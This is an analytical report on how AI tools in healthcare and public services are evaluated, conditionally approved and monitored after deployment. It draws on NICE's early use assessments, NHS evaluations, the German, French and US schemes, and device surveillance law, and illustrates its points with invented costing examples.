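Finding more cancers is good only if they would have caused harm. Some grow so slowly that the woman would never have noticed them. Detecting one of these, known as overdiagnosis, raises sensitivity but exposes her to needless treatment. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the extra cancers as a sign of benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The panel may well be right, since the rise in sensitivity was in invasive cancers, whereas worries about overdiagnosis centre on the earliest, non-invasive kind. But this evidence is indirect, and only longer follow-up could confirm the benefit.

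The trial's main outcome was the interval cancer rate, which was 12 per cent lower with the AI. In groups of about 53,000 women, that is roughly 82 interval cancers against 93. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. Because 1.18 is below 1.20, the researchers met their goal of showing that AI-supported reading was not more than 20 per cent worse, but they did not show that it prevents interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) quotes a radiologist, Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who nevertheless calls the 12 per cent reduction clinically relevant.

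Screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer in both groups (its specificity), so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, which suggests a saving, but the trial did not compare that saving with the price of the software or the cost of treating the additional cancers.

Miranda Gómez also points out that the trial tested one AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. Other programmes can't assume the same results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools studies of AI reading mammograms on its own, using a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average is about 0.89, but the plausible range for a new setting is 0.73 to 0.96. Even with a shared evaluation, each screening programme would still need to do a local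 check.

### Thirteen evaluations in the NHS

England ran independent evaluations through its AI in Health and Care Award, which allocated more than £100 million between 2020 and 2024. NHS England has published lessons from the evaluations of 13 products that were ready for use at several sites. The products include tools for reading scans, sorting referrals and predicting which patients will miss appointments.

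The evaluations covered eight domains: safety, accuracy, effectiveness, value, fit with sites, implementation, feasibility of scaling up, and sustainability. The first four concern what the product does, and the last four concern the places that adopt it. Under the last four, the evaluators asked, for instance, whether staff accepted the product, what hindered installation, whether it would work with another hospital's computers, and how the company would price and retrain it.

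All 13 evaluation plans covered the economic case. Nine included a comparison of accuracy with current care, and seven included patient outcomes. Only two listed the effect on clinical decisions as a separate question, though ten covered how patients or clinicians viewed and used the tool. An economic model depends on accuracy, clinical decisions and patient outcomes, so some of these models probably needed assumptions or evidence from other studies to fill the gaps.

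Independent testing was useful for checking accuracy, as some evaluators got different results from the company's. It also revealed that clinicians at the sites testing one tool, which analyses chest images, were not using its results to guide care. The evaluators had planned to compare four sites that would use the tool with four that would not, but they recruited only two sites, which sent fewer images than expected. The team instead compared the AI's output with past assessments and asked 60 clinicians how they would use the tool. NHS England warns that an evaluation that switches to retrospective data may not provide all the evidence NICE needs.

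Much of the trouble arose because the evaluators joined after the products had been selected, when the companies had already planned where and how to introduce them. That limited the choice of sites, the time for collecting data and the scope for randomisation. The companies also led the projects, and some hospitals had little capacity or motivation to take part. NHS England now recommends that vendors, evaluators and sites plan together and allow at least two years for a multi-site evaluation, including several months to measure existing practice and several more for staff to get used to the tool.

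The evaluators, companies and NICE sometimes disagreed about which tier a tool for administrative efficiency belonged in, and how much risk it posed to patients if it went wrong. NICE puts triage software in tier A if it has no effect on care decisions or access to care, and in tier C if it does. A company with an interest in avoiding standard 14 should not be the only one to decide whether its software has such an effect.

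These lessons are mostly about planning. They come from a review done in late 2022 and early 2023, when only four of the 13 projects had interim results.

### Assessing AI on thin evidence

Canada's Drug Agency found similar gaps in its first full assessment of an AI product, RapidAI, which helps doctors detect strokes. *PD11 First Comprehensive Assessment Of Artificial Intelligence At Canada’s Drug Agency* (Young, Lachance and colleagues, 2025) describes the agency's review of the software's accuracy, effectiveness, cost-effectiveness, ethics and practical requirements. Weak evidence suggested that the software could save a clinically important amount of time. Its effects on other clinical outcomes were very uncertain, and the reviewers found no relevant economic evaluations. The agency's expert panel could not recommend for or against using it.

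A result like that may frustrate a hospital that has to decide anyway, but it shows the hospital and the vendor which studies are missing. Time saved is also an imperfect proxy for patients' recovery. In a separate trial at four stroke centres, an automated alert brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes, but the researchers had not designed the trial to show whether patients recovered better.

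HTA bodies have begun to adapt their checklists to AI. *OP08 Health Technology Assessments Of Artificial Intelligence* (Batten, Needham-Taylor and colleagues, 2025) lists seven areas that Health Technology Wales considers. Only one is mainly about the model and its training data. The other six are the tool's place in the care pathway, the patients it is for, the staff who use it and their training, barriers to fair use, continued monitoring, and data security and usability.

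Economic studies of AI now have a reporting standard, CHEERS-AI, which pharmaphorum's *NICE trumpets new standard for health AI evaluations* describes. It extends CHEERS, a general checklist for reporting economic evaluations. The additions include whether the health worker keeps the final decision, how the AI learns over time, and how its developers built it, including the training data. These details affect costs. A tool needs more staff time if a doctor reviews every output, and an estimate for one version may not hold after retraining. CHEERS-AI helps a second buyer judge whether an existing study applies to their own case, which a pooled evaluation depends on. It sets no pass mark, and following it does not fix a badly designed study.

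### Whether proof needs a randomised trial

Bahadori, Buckle and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Digital Health Technologies*, argue that NICE's framework is static and relies too heavily on clinical trials. Small companies struggle to pay for trials, and an algorithm may change before the trial ends. Their example is KardiaMobile, a portable heart monitor with AI, which was poorly suited to traditional trial methods and lacked economic evidence of the kind NICE accepts. They want NICE to assess products in stages, test them in controlled real-world settings and revise its standards as data arrive. Their paper is a viewpoint and contains no new data.

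NICE accepts some evidence from studies other than randomised trials, so the complaint about trials is overstated. For products that treat patients, it prefers randomised trials where they are appropriate but may accept good comparative studies from routine care. For other tier C products, it lists several acceptable designs. It asks for real-world evidence in every tier, and for software that will change, it wants the company and evaluator to agree on how to report changes in performance. In the NHS award, two of the 13 evaluations were randomised trials. The others compared results before and after the tool was introduced, and some also used matched sites without the tool. These designs let vendors update their products during the study.

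That flexibility can make it hard to tell whether the AI caused an improvement. After sites introduced one stroke tool, more of their patients had a procedure to remove clots. But the rate may have been rising across the country anyway, so the interim report could not attribute the increase to the AI. The platform also let doctors view scans remotely, which might have helped without the AI. Randomisation would have accounted for the national trend, and giving the control group remote viewing without AI would have isolated the AI's effect.

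Randomised trials can be quick, and how long a study takes may depend more on how soon its outcome appears than on whether it is randomised. The Kenyan trial enrolled 9,691 patients in under three months, because the researchers could switch the model on or off for each clinician and needed only 14 days of follow-up. The Swedish trial took years because interval cancers take years to appear.

Bahadori and colleagues' criticism that the framework is static is stronger. NICE expected to review it annually, and AI vendors may replace a model several times a year. But if the standards changed with live data, companies would be unsure what to prove, and a weak product could look acceptable only because the standard had changed. It seems safer to keep the standards stable and update the evidence on each product more often.

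### Benchmark scores as evidence

Much of the evidence on general-purpose AI models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring method. A benchmark score is like the result of an accuracy study, often one done on cases unlike the buyer's own. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, call benchmarks a necessary starting point but not enough to validate real-world performance. One reason is that test questions can leak into a model's training data and inflate its score. Most of the team work at Google, which has an interest in how people evaluate its models, but here they are conceding a limit of benchmarks.

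A benchmark usually has no comparator in the HTA sense and measures no outcome. Some benchmarks also report human scores, but a person answering the same questions is not equivalent to the service a buyer already runs. GPT-4 outscored doctors on written cases, but its score did not predict how well doctors would do with its help.

Suppose the invented AI assistant for drafting letters to housing applicants gets 90 per cent of its drafts right in a test. An officer needs 12 minutes to write a letter and 5 minutes to check a draft. If officers send the correct drafts and rewrite the rest, the average letter takes 5 + (0.1 × 12), or 6.2 minutes, which saves about 97 hours over 1,000 letters. If officers distrust the tool and rewrite half the drafts, the average is 5 + (0.5 × 12), or 11 minutes, and the saving is about 17 hours. With staff time at £25 an hour and software costing £1,000, the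 council gains about £1,400 in the first case and loses about £600 in the second, although the test score is the same. Neither calculation measures whether applicants got the right answer sooner, or how many received a wrong letter because an officer missed the mistake.

The UK Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, an annex to its evaluation manual, the Magenta Book, covers the effects of using AI in public services, not technical benchmarks. It advises evaluators to consider an experiment first, then other designs if an experiment is not feasible or appropriate. Because AI is digital, a department can often choose at random who gets the tool, who gets it earlier, or who gets encouragement and training to use it. The NHS evaluators found randomisation much harder, partly because some hospitals already had the tools. The Treasury's advice works best when the buyer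 plans the evaluation before the rollout.

HM Treasury also tells evaluators to describe the comparison group clearly and to record how the service works before AI is introduced. A Polish study reported by Sánchez shows why the timing could matter. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics introduced an AI tool, and in 22.4 per cent of those done without AI afterwards. The doctors may have lost some skill, but the study was not randomised, so something else may explain the fall. If they did lose skill, a comparison made only after the rollout would overstate the AI's benefit.

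Workplace experiments are possible outside health too. The Evaluation Task Force's *New Guidance for Evaluating the Impact of AI Tools*, which introduces the annex, lists field experiments on generative AI with software developers among its examples of best practice. But HM Treasury says few impact evaluations of AI in government exist so far.

### Which standards carry over

The four standards on value would apply to AI with little change, and they would fill the largest gap in benchmark evidence. A vendor or buyer would have to say what the model is for, how people do the job now, how they would do it with the model, and what should improve. General-purpose models often lack the stated use that this requires.

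The tiers would transfer if the evaluator applied them to uses instead of models. A department might use the same model to tidy meeting notes and to rank benefit claims. Tidying notes needs a pilot and a budget estimate. Ranking claims affects people's income, so it should require a comparative study that measures outcomes, as in tier C. The evaluator should decide which tier applies because of the disputes in the NHS award.

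The use of real-world evidence would transfer well to AI. NICE suggests running an AI product in "silent mode", where it processes local data but nobody acts on the results. A council could run the housing assistant on last month's letters and have officers compare its drafts with what they sent. This would cheaply add local evidence to a shared evaluation, but it would test only accuracy, since no officer would be relying on the drafts.

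The economic standards would transfer, but without the QALY, which makes little sense for housing letters. Where an analysis can't use QALYs, NICE allows a cost-consequences analysis, which lists costs and effects without combining them. Buyers could then weigh the staff hours, wrong letters and complaints themselves. Standards on credibility with UK health professionals and on reliable health information would need equivalents from other fields. Applying the standard on training data would depend on what vendors are willing or obliged to disclose.

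NICE's practice of linking new accuracy results to older outcome studies looks especially useful for models that change often. A shared body could run one good trial of the housing assistant, then test only the accuracy of each new version. This would be safe only while officers used the new version much as they had used the one in the trial. If an update let the assistant send letters without an officer's check, the trial results would no longer apply, even if the new version were more accurate.

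## Conditional approval while evidence is gathered

Few health products have evidence of this kind when they first go on sale. Waiting for it leaves patients without products that work, but a health system that doesn't wait may pay for ineffective ones for years. Conditional approval is a compromise in which the health system uses or pays for a product for a limited time while the vendor gathers specified further evidence, and then decides again.

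Conditional approval makes sense only if the evidence arrives, somebody withdraws the product when the evidence is bad, and any harm in the meantime is small enough to accept.

### NICE's early use route

NICE launched its conditional route in 2022 as early value assessment and now calls it early use assessment. It is only for products that could meet a pressing NHS need. In *NICE’s early value assessment* (2025), Lovell, Barnish and colleagues put the usual time from scoping to guidance at about six months: eight weeks to write the scope and recruit specialist committee members, nine for the evidence report, and seven for the guidance and public consultation. They work at PenTAG, a University of Exeter group that had by then written the evidence reports for five of these assessments.

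Reviewers have to take shortcuts to keep to that timetable. *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a chapter of NICE's HealthTech manual, allows them to leave out steps of a full systematic review and use intermediate outcomes. If they find no directly relevant studies, they may use studies of other patients or settings. Economic analysis is often limited too. Lovell and colleagues found that, of nine assessments NICE published or updated in the year to September 2025, four had a new or adapted economic model. Two had only cost analyses, one described costs and outcomes in words, and two only specified what a model should contain.

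The committee has to find that a product has "plausible potential" to meet the need and offer value for money, but not that it works. It also has to be satisfied that the NHS can manage the risks of early use. It can then make any recommendation available in a routine assessment except unconditional use. If it recommends conditional use, the NHS can pay for the product from its core budget. If it asks for more research, hospitals should get the product only through the company, a research project or other non-core funding.

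A NICE committee needs more confidence in a product's value if using it involves large costs that the NHS cannot recover. NICE also tells committees to consider whether existing studies would answer the question anyway, and how a recommendation might affect those studies. This precaution is sensible because a hospital that can already use a product has less reason to join a trial in which half its patients go without it.

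Each conditional recommendation comes with an evidence generation plan. Shortly before the committee first meets, NICE staff assess whether companies could fill the main evidence gaps within three years, and what data and funding are available. The committee then lists the uncertainties that matter for the next decision. The plan suggests how to resolve them, but it isn't a study protocol. The company has to secure funding, choose the hospitals, run the study and submit the results, ideally with data on individual patients.

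NICE checks after six months that the company has started gathering evidence, asks about progress at 12 months and expects a report every year after that. When the period ends, it reassesses the product for routine use. It can do this through technology appraisal, which may lead to a recommendation that obliges the NHS to fund the product. A company that finishes early can ask for an early reassessment, but NICE may make it wait for competitors covered by the same guidance.

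NICE conditionally recommends at least one product in most assessments, but many products are not recommended. Wong and McArthur, in *Learning While Using*, counted 12 assessments in the year to June 2026, covering 89 products. NICE conditionally recommended 41 of the products (46 per cent), with at least one recommended in 11 of the 12 assessments. Wong and McArthur work for a consultancy that advises companies on market access, and one person did the review. Achiaw, Chabalowska and colleagues at the University of Glasgow found a similar pattern over a longer period. Their paper, *Factors Influencing NICE Early Use Assessments of Digital HealthTech*, examined 22 assessments published by the end of 2025. NICE recommended early use in 12, restricted the products to research in two and split its verdict in eight.

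### Five AI tools for prostate scans

In October 2026 NICE published draft guidance on seven AI tools that mark suspicious areas on prostate MRI scans. According to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*, hospitals could use five of them with NHS funding for two years: AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID, Prostate Intelligence and QP-Prostate. NICE wants more research on the other two, hProstate and mdprostate.

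The case for acting early is strong. NICE's scope, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026), describes a shortage of specialist radiologists, who read scans in the order they arrive, whatever the urgency. Between October 2021 and June 2024, only 29 per cent of people whose referral led to a diagnosis of urological cancer got that diagnosis within 28 days. The comparison is with a radiologist reading the scan without AI. A radiologist still makes the final decision with any of the tools, and the software does not learn from the scans it processes in the hospital.

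Over the two years, the companies must measure the tools' accuracy in routine use and their effects on biopsy numbers, waiting times, radiologists' workload and patient outcomes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, the urologist Prabhakar Rajan warns against confusing promising performance on scans with better outcomes for patients. He also wants evidence that the tools work equally well for different patient groups.

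Two years is long enough to count biopsies and measure waiting times, but probably too short to learn whether fewer men die of prostate cancer or have unnecessary treatment, since many of these tumours grow slowly. The reassessment will therefore have to link intermediate results to older studies of patient outcomes. Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI tools that spot bowel cancer warnings earlier* reports that NICE's committee proposed four years for five AI tools that help doctors find growths during a colonoscopy. NICE normally allows more than three years only in exceptional circumstances.

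Some hospitals were already using three of the seven prostate tools when NICE wrote the scope, so they have a record of how they worked beforehand only if they kept good data at the time. Hospitals also want the tools for different reasons. One may want to miss fewer cancers, another to move urgent scans up the queue, and a third to save reading time. Evidence on reading time from one hospital won't show whether radiologists at another will miss fewer cancers.

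The assessment also took longer than six months. NICE began work on 19 January 2026 and planned to publish final guidance on 12 November, nearly ten months later. Even the draft did not appear until 23 October. On 2 December, Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft. The article also calls the tools "recommended following NICE's two-year evidence generation period", although that period begins only when NICE publishes the final guidance. A hospital manager who read it could easily think that the evidence had already been gathered.

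### Germany, France and the United States

Other health systems give the vendor less time or a stronger reason to produce data.

| Scheme | Time limit | Payment in the meantime | If the evidence doesn't arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE early use | Usually three years | NHS may pay, but no hospital has to buy | NICE may withdraw the recommendation |
| Germany's DiGA | One year, extendable to two | Statutory insurers must pay | BfArM removes the app |
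| France's PECAN | One year, not renewable | Flat rate set by the state | Payment stops |
| US coverage with evidence development | None fixed in advance | Medicare pays only within an approved study or registry | Medicare can keep the restriction or end coverage |

Germany's scheme covers health apps, known as DiGA (digital health applications). The regulator, BfArM, can provisionally list an app with no proof of benefit if its maker makes a plausible case that the app helps patients and submits an evaluation plan written by an independent institution. In the first year the maker largely sets its own price, within ceilings. From the thirteenth month a price negotiated with the insurers' national association applies, and if the negotiations finish late, the maker has to repay the difference.

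BfArM has made many provisional listings permanent and has removed other apps, so removal is a real possibility in Germany. Insurers' main complaint is that they can spend a year paying the price a company sets for an app that turns out not to work, and they don't get that money back.

France introduced PECAN, its early funding route for digital devices, in 2023. A company must apply for ordinary reimbursement within months of entering the scheme, so its studies have to be well advanced when it enters. This limits how long the state pays for an unproven product, but the scheme gives little help to a small company that has not yet begun a trial.

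Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, has the most direct way of getting data. Under coverage with evidence development, it pays for a product only when the patient is in an approved study or registry, so a hospital that collects no data isn't paid for it. The drawback is that this arrangement can last for years. Medicare imposed it in 2013 on brain scans for amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, and didn't lift it until 2023. Until then, Medicare didn't cover the scan for patients whose hospitals weren't taking part.

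### Whether the evidence arrives

Evidence has been slow to arrive under NICE's scheme. According to a commentary by Lovell and colleagues, NICE had published 21 early value assessments by May 2025. Nineteen recommended use while evidence was generated, and 17 of those had a plan for generating it. Eleven plans allowed three years, three allowed two, one allowed four, and two gave no period. No assessment had completed its evidence collection when the commentary came out that October, but most of the deadlines had not yet passed, and the PenTAG team expected the first reassessments in 2026.

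NICE's recent backing for CaRi-Heart, which British Heart Foundation's *AI technology that predicts heart attacks approved for NHS use* (2026) also announced, is encouraging because it shows that a vendor can return with evidence that satisfies NICE. In this case, that took more than three and a half years from the first guidance. We can't tell from one product how often companies manage this, or whether conditional use helps them do it. The two counts of NICE's early use work presented in November 2026, one by Wong and McArthur and the other by Achiaw and colleagues, both analyse what NICE recommended and why, but neither reports how any evidence period ended.

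Medicines have a longer record, and it is discouraging. For years, NICE has let the NHS pay for some drugs, especially cancer drugs, while companies collect more data. Lovell and colleagues cite two reviews of these arrangements, which found widespread failure to supply the agreed data, studies that did not address the key uncertainties, and highly variable quality. Maxwell Barnish, a member of the PenTAG team, also worked on one of the reviews, so the commentary is not entirely independent of them. Drugs should be the easier case, because drug companies are generally richer than app developers and more used to running trials.

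The plans for devices and software have one advantage over the agreements for drugs, which is that they usually specify the outcomes and settings in more detail. However, NICE has set no quality standard for the data, and most plans rely on routine NHS records, which often lack the information an assessor needs. There has been only one round of dedicated public funding, which paid for seven projects. Other companies must find their own funding, with no guarantee that the results will help them sell their products.

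Delay also matters more when the period is short. If a company has only just begun its study at NICE's six-month check, it has used a sixth of a three-year period, but a quarter of the two years proposed for the prostate tools. NHS England recommends at least two years for an evaluation at several hospitals, so the prostate companies have almost no time to spare.

### Whether anyone withdraws a weak product

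NICE can withdraw a conditional recommendation at any time, for example if there is a serious safety concern, the company isn't collecting evidence, or a study won't answer the essential questions. Withdrawal isn't automatic in these cases. Lovell and colleagues see no clear consequence for a company that collects poor data, apart from a higher risk of a negative recommendation later.

By the time the conditional approval period ends, it is expensive for a hospital to stop using the software. The hospital has trained its staff, connected the software to its records and rearranged its clinics. It can't recover most of what it spent, and it may have to spend more to go back to the old system. Patients and clinicians who like the software will object, and without good data nobody can prove them wrong.

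Many decisions will also be close, because a company has an incentive to set its price at the most a buyer would pay, and at that price even a useful product is barely worth buying. The PenTAG team says a quick assessment is good at identifying clear winners and losers but unsuited to borderline cases. The simple model built for the first decision may not help much with the second, because new data will probably require a model with a different structure.

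Germany avoids part of this problem by making removal the default. A provisional listing ends unless the company proves its product's benefit, so BfArM doesn't have to start a dispute to remove it. NICE's conditional recommendations also last for a fixed period, and NICE could easily write a firm rule that late or inadequate evidence ends them. Enforcing that rule against a popular product would be harder.

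### Harm in the meantime

NICE tends to choose low-risk products for early use, such as digital versions of rehabilitation or talking therapy. But Lovell and colleagues point out that a low-risk product used by many people may carry as much total risk as a high-risk product used by few. For example, an AI tool that caused one serious missed diagnosis in every 10,000 scans would harm ten people over 100,000 scans. A drug that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would harm the same number among 1,000 patients.

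A tool that doesn't work also harms patients who never use it, because it spends money that could have gone to their care. Under the traditional approach, the company bears the financial risk until it has good evidence, and patients who would have benefited miss out during the delay. Early use moves the financial risk to the NHS and therefore to its other patients, especially if public money also pays for the study.

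The main safeguard for the prostate tools is the radiologist, who reviews every scan. This helps, but false AI suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in one experiment, which is a reason not to rely on it completely. Companies must also monitor safety and report concerns to the MHRA and NICE, so much of the monitoring is left to the companies, which have the most to lose from a bad report.

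### Adopt, wait, or adopt and study

Value-of-information analysis estimates the value of learning more before making a decision. It compares the best choice a buyer could make on current evidence with the choices it could make after a study. An invented example shows how the evidence, the power to withdraw and the interim harm affect one another.

A health system expects to use an AI scan reader for five years. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the tool is good and brings a net benefit of £4 million a year, and a 40 per cent chance that it is bad and causes a net loss of £3 million a year, including the value of any harm to patients. Installing the tool costs £2 million, which the health system can't recover, and removing it costs £1 million. A study costs £1 million, takes two years and, for simplicity, always gives the right answer.

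| Choice | Result if good (60%) | Result if bad (40%) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Adopt now without a study | £18m | −£17m | £4.0m |
| Wait for the study, then decide | £9m | −£1m | £5.0m |
| Adopt now and run the study | £17m | −£10m | £6.2m |

In the last row, a good tool earns £20 million over five years, minus £2 million for installation and £1 million for the study. A bad one loses £6 million over two years and costs another £4 million to install, study and remove. Before subtracting the cost of the study, adopting the tool with a study is worth £7.2 million, compared with £4 million without one. The information is therefore worth £3.2 million to the health system, which should be willing to pay up to that much for the study.

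If removal costs £4 million, adopting with a study is worth £5 million, the same as waiting. If removal costs more, the health system should wait.

It also changes if the evidence might not arrive. If the study produces nothing usable and the health system keeps the tool anyway, the expected result falls to £3 million. Suppose waiting would guarantee an answer, because the vendor could sell nothing until it had one. Early adoption is then better only if its chance of producing a usable result is above 62.5 per cent. Given the record of the conditionally funded medicines, a buyer should not assume the chance is that high.

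The example also shows why buyers find it hard to carry out a threat to remove a tool. After two years without a result, the health system still believes there is a 60 per cent chance the tool is good. Keeping it for another three years has an expected value of £3.6 million, while removing it costs £1 million. The health system will therefore keep it, and a vendor that foresees this has less reason to finish the study.

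Committing to automatic removal could therefore be worthwhile, even though carrying it out would be costly. If the commitment raised the chance of a usable result from 50 to 90 per cent, the expected value of early adoption would rise from £4.6 million to about £5.4 million. The commitment would not be worth making if the vendor would finish the study anyway, or couldn't finish it under any pressure.

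NICE doesn't require this kind of analysis for early use assessments. Lovell and colleagues want assessors to do it more often where feasible, and to include the cost of reversing a decision, but acknowledge that assessors often lack the time and expertise. Real analyses are also harder than the example because studies can mislead and nobody knows the probabilities exactly. Even a rough analysis would make a committee write down the cost of reversing its decision.

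### A conditional contract for AI

A public buyer of AI could copy the arrangement in a contract. Suppose the 40 councils considering an AI assistant for housing letters buy it for one year and for one stated purpose, drafting letters that an officer checks before sending. The shared evaluator writes an evidence generation plan to accompany the contract.

Before any council starts using the assistant, all 40 spend three months recording how long letters take, how many contain mistakes and how many applicants complain. A randomly chosen half then get the assistant, and the other half serve as the comparison group until they get it six months later. This would be a better study than most of those in the NHS award, and it would be feasible because the councils would plan it before the rollout.

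The councils should also agree in advance what result would justify renewal. With the times and costs in the earlier example, the assistant covers its cost if it saves 40 hours per 1,000 letters, or 2.4 minutes per letter. To save that much, officers must rewrite no more than about 38 per cent of the drafts. The councils would set a separate limit for wrong letters that reach applicants, because saved staff time doesn't make up for wrongly telling a family that it has no right to a home.

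The contract could borrow from several countries. As in Germany, someone other than the vendor would write the plan, and the contract would end unless the councils renewed it. As with Medicare, the councils would pay only for offices that took part in the study. They could also hold back part of the fee until the vendor supplied the promised data. NICE's regular checks are worth copying too, but a one-year contract would need them every couple of months.

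The councils can make withdrawal easier by planning for it. They could keep the old letter templates, have officers still write some letters themselves, and require the vendor to return the councils' data in a usable form. As in the scan reader example, easier removal makes early adoption safer and the threat to leave more believable.

Problems with AI can show up sooner than problems with cancer screening. A council learns within weeks whether a letter was late or wrong, so a year may be enough. Evidence takes longer to gather for uses such as ranking benefit claims, where a wrongful refusal may come to light only after a long appeal. The vendor may also replace the model during the year, and the councils would then be renewing a different product from the one they had studied.

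### Leverage over a product already on sale

Conditional approval gives a health system leverage because the vendor wants the system's money. German insurers cover most of the population, so an app loses most of its potential paying users if BfArM removes it from the list. NICE has less leverage over devices because hospitals can buy them without its approval, as some did with the prostate tools already in NHS use.

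Most AI vendors would have still less to lose. If each of the 40 councils pays £20,000 a year, the contract is worth £800,000 a year. That might be a large part of a small housing software company's income, and the company would probably agree to a lot of data collection to keep the contract. But the sum would be trivial to the large developer whose general-purpose model the software runs on. The councils would therefore have leverage mainly over the software company, which knows less than the developer about how the model was built.

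Councils could gain some bargaining power by buying together, and a national government could gain more. But a conditional contract can't keep an AI product off the market, and ending the contract may not even stop officers from using AI. An officer who has lost the licensed assistant can paste an applicant's details into a free chatbot. If officers in the comparison group were already doing this, it could also spoil the study.

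Buyers of AI hold the evidence themselves, whereas NICE often has to get it from others. The councils own the letters, corrections and complaints, so they can find out whether the assistant helps without the vendor's involvement, though they need its permission to publish. NICE makes the company responsible for the evidence and then has to chase the company for it. For AI in public services, it would often be better to make the buyer responsible and require the vendor to supply only what no one else can.

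Publication might also influence vendors that don't need the contract. If 40 councils reported that officers had rewritten half of the assistant's drafts, companies considering it for similar work would want to know, and their business may matter more to the vendor than the councils' does. But this depends on other buyers wanting the product for similar work. A large developer could reasonably reply that housing letters are a tiny part of what its model does.

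## Surveillance and reassessment after deployment

An evaluation describes a product as it was when tested. After that, the vendor updates the software, hospitals use it on new kinds of patients, and staff may check its output less carefully as they come to trust it. Post-market surveillance, the systematic collection of safety and performance data on products in use, should catch the problems these changes cause.

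### Waiting for reports or measuring performance

Passive surveillance depends on someone noticing a problem and reporting it, while active surveillance measures performance at regular intervals, whether or not anyone has complained. A passive system would record a tumour missed by an AI scan reader only if a doctor spotted the miss, suspected the software and filled in a form. In an active system, radiologists might reread a random sample of scans each month without the AI and compare their readings with the AI's.

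Reports work best for failures that are rare, serious and obvious, such as an infusion pump that stops. They can also reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. But they don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many errors went unreported or, often, how many times people used the product. Ten reports about software that reads scans could mean ten errors in 1,000 scans or ten in a million. Reports also may not reveal that the share of tumours it misses has risen from 10 to 15 per cent, because each miss still looks like an ordinary one.

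Active measurement does give a rate, but it takes more work because someone has to establish the right answer for every case in the sample. For cancer screening, that can mean waiting years to see which patients develop cancer.

### What the law requires

The EU's medical device law, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires every manufacturer to follow a written plan for actively gathering data on its device's quality, performance and safety throughout the device's life. Manufacturers must report serious incidents within fixed deadlines, even if they are unsure whether an incident qualifies. They must also report any statistically significant rise in lesser incidents or expected side effects that could upset the balance of benefit and risk. This last rule, called trend reporting, suits AI well because a loss of accuracy appears as a rise in the error rate. However, the manufacturer chooses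 the statistical method and the observation period.

Britain adopted similar rules in June 2025. Under the MHRA's guidance, *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2025), incidents include inaccurate results from a diagnostic device that then support a clinical decision, as well as device malfunctions. The manufacturer must report an incident if it led, or could have led, to death or a serious decline in someone's health, including through a missed or late diagnosis. Manufacturers must also seek feedback from users and monitor publicly available safety information about competitors' similar products.

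American law relies more on reports. Device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions that hurt nobody. The FDA can order a manufacturer to run a surveillance study, but only for certain devices.

| | EU | Great Britain | United States |
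|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's usual deadline for a serious incident | 15 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| Death or unexpected serious harm | 10 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| Urgent threat to public health | 2 days | 2 days | 5 working days, if it needs immediate action |
| Active data gathering | Every device | Every device | Mainly when the FDA requires it |
| Periodic safety report, moderate and high risk | Every one or two years | Every one or two years | Not for most cleared devices |

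In Britain, few of the periodic reports reach the regulator, the MHRA. Manufacturers of moderate- and high-risk devices send theirs to the approved body that certified the device, and the MHRA sees a report only if it asks for it. For most devices in the lowest-risk class, Class I, manufacturers need only update the report every three years, and no approved body reviews it. Many AI products are in Class I because their manufacturers classified them that way.

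The European Commission proposed loosening some of the EU rules in December 2025. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) explains that after the first year, makers of higher-risk devices would update their safety reports every two years instead of annually, unless something significant changed. They would also have 30 days to report less critical serious incidents. A two-year interval is long for software that may change several times between reports.

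### What regulators and HTA bodies do with the data

A regulator uses surveillance data to decide whether a product is still safe enough to sell. Under the EU Regulation, a national authority assesses each serious incident, monitors the manufacturer's investigation and can open its own investigation. It can demand the documents it needs and require the manufacturer to correct the problem. The manufacturer must warn users in a public notice that doesn't understate the risk. Authorities coordinate their assessments when the same problem appears in several countries.

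The Regulation also requires the European Commission to search a shared database, Eudamed, for patterns across countries. Eudamed is years late, and its incident module was not among the first four to become compulsory in May 2026.

An HTA body asks whether a product is still worth using. A safe product can stop being good value because ordinary care has improved or a cheaper competitor has appeared. NICE reassesses products when a conditional approval ends, and it also evaluates some types of product already in wide use to find out whether the more expensive versions are worth the extra money. But under British surveillance rules, manufacturers' periodic reports go to approved bodies and the MHRA, not to NICE. An HTA body may therefore have to ask for data that the manufacturer has already analysed for those reports.

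### Reports and recalls of AI devices

The US system for reporting medical device incidents has produced very little information about AI devices. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) linked 823 AI devices cleared by the FDA to the agency's public database of incident reports. They found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. A handful of products accounted for the great majority of these, and most devices had none. They concluded that the system was inadequate for judging the safety of these devices, because reports often lacked basic information and the standard problem categories didn't fit failures such as a model losing accuracy when the patient population changes.

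The reports are often hard to interpret. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 (25 per cent) might involve the AI. Another 148 (34 per cent) didn't contain enough information to tell.

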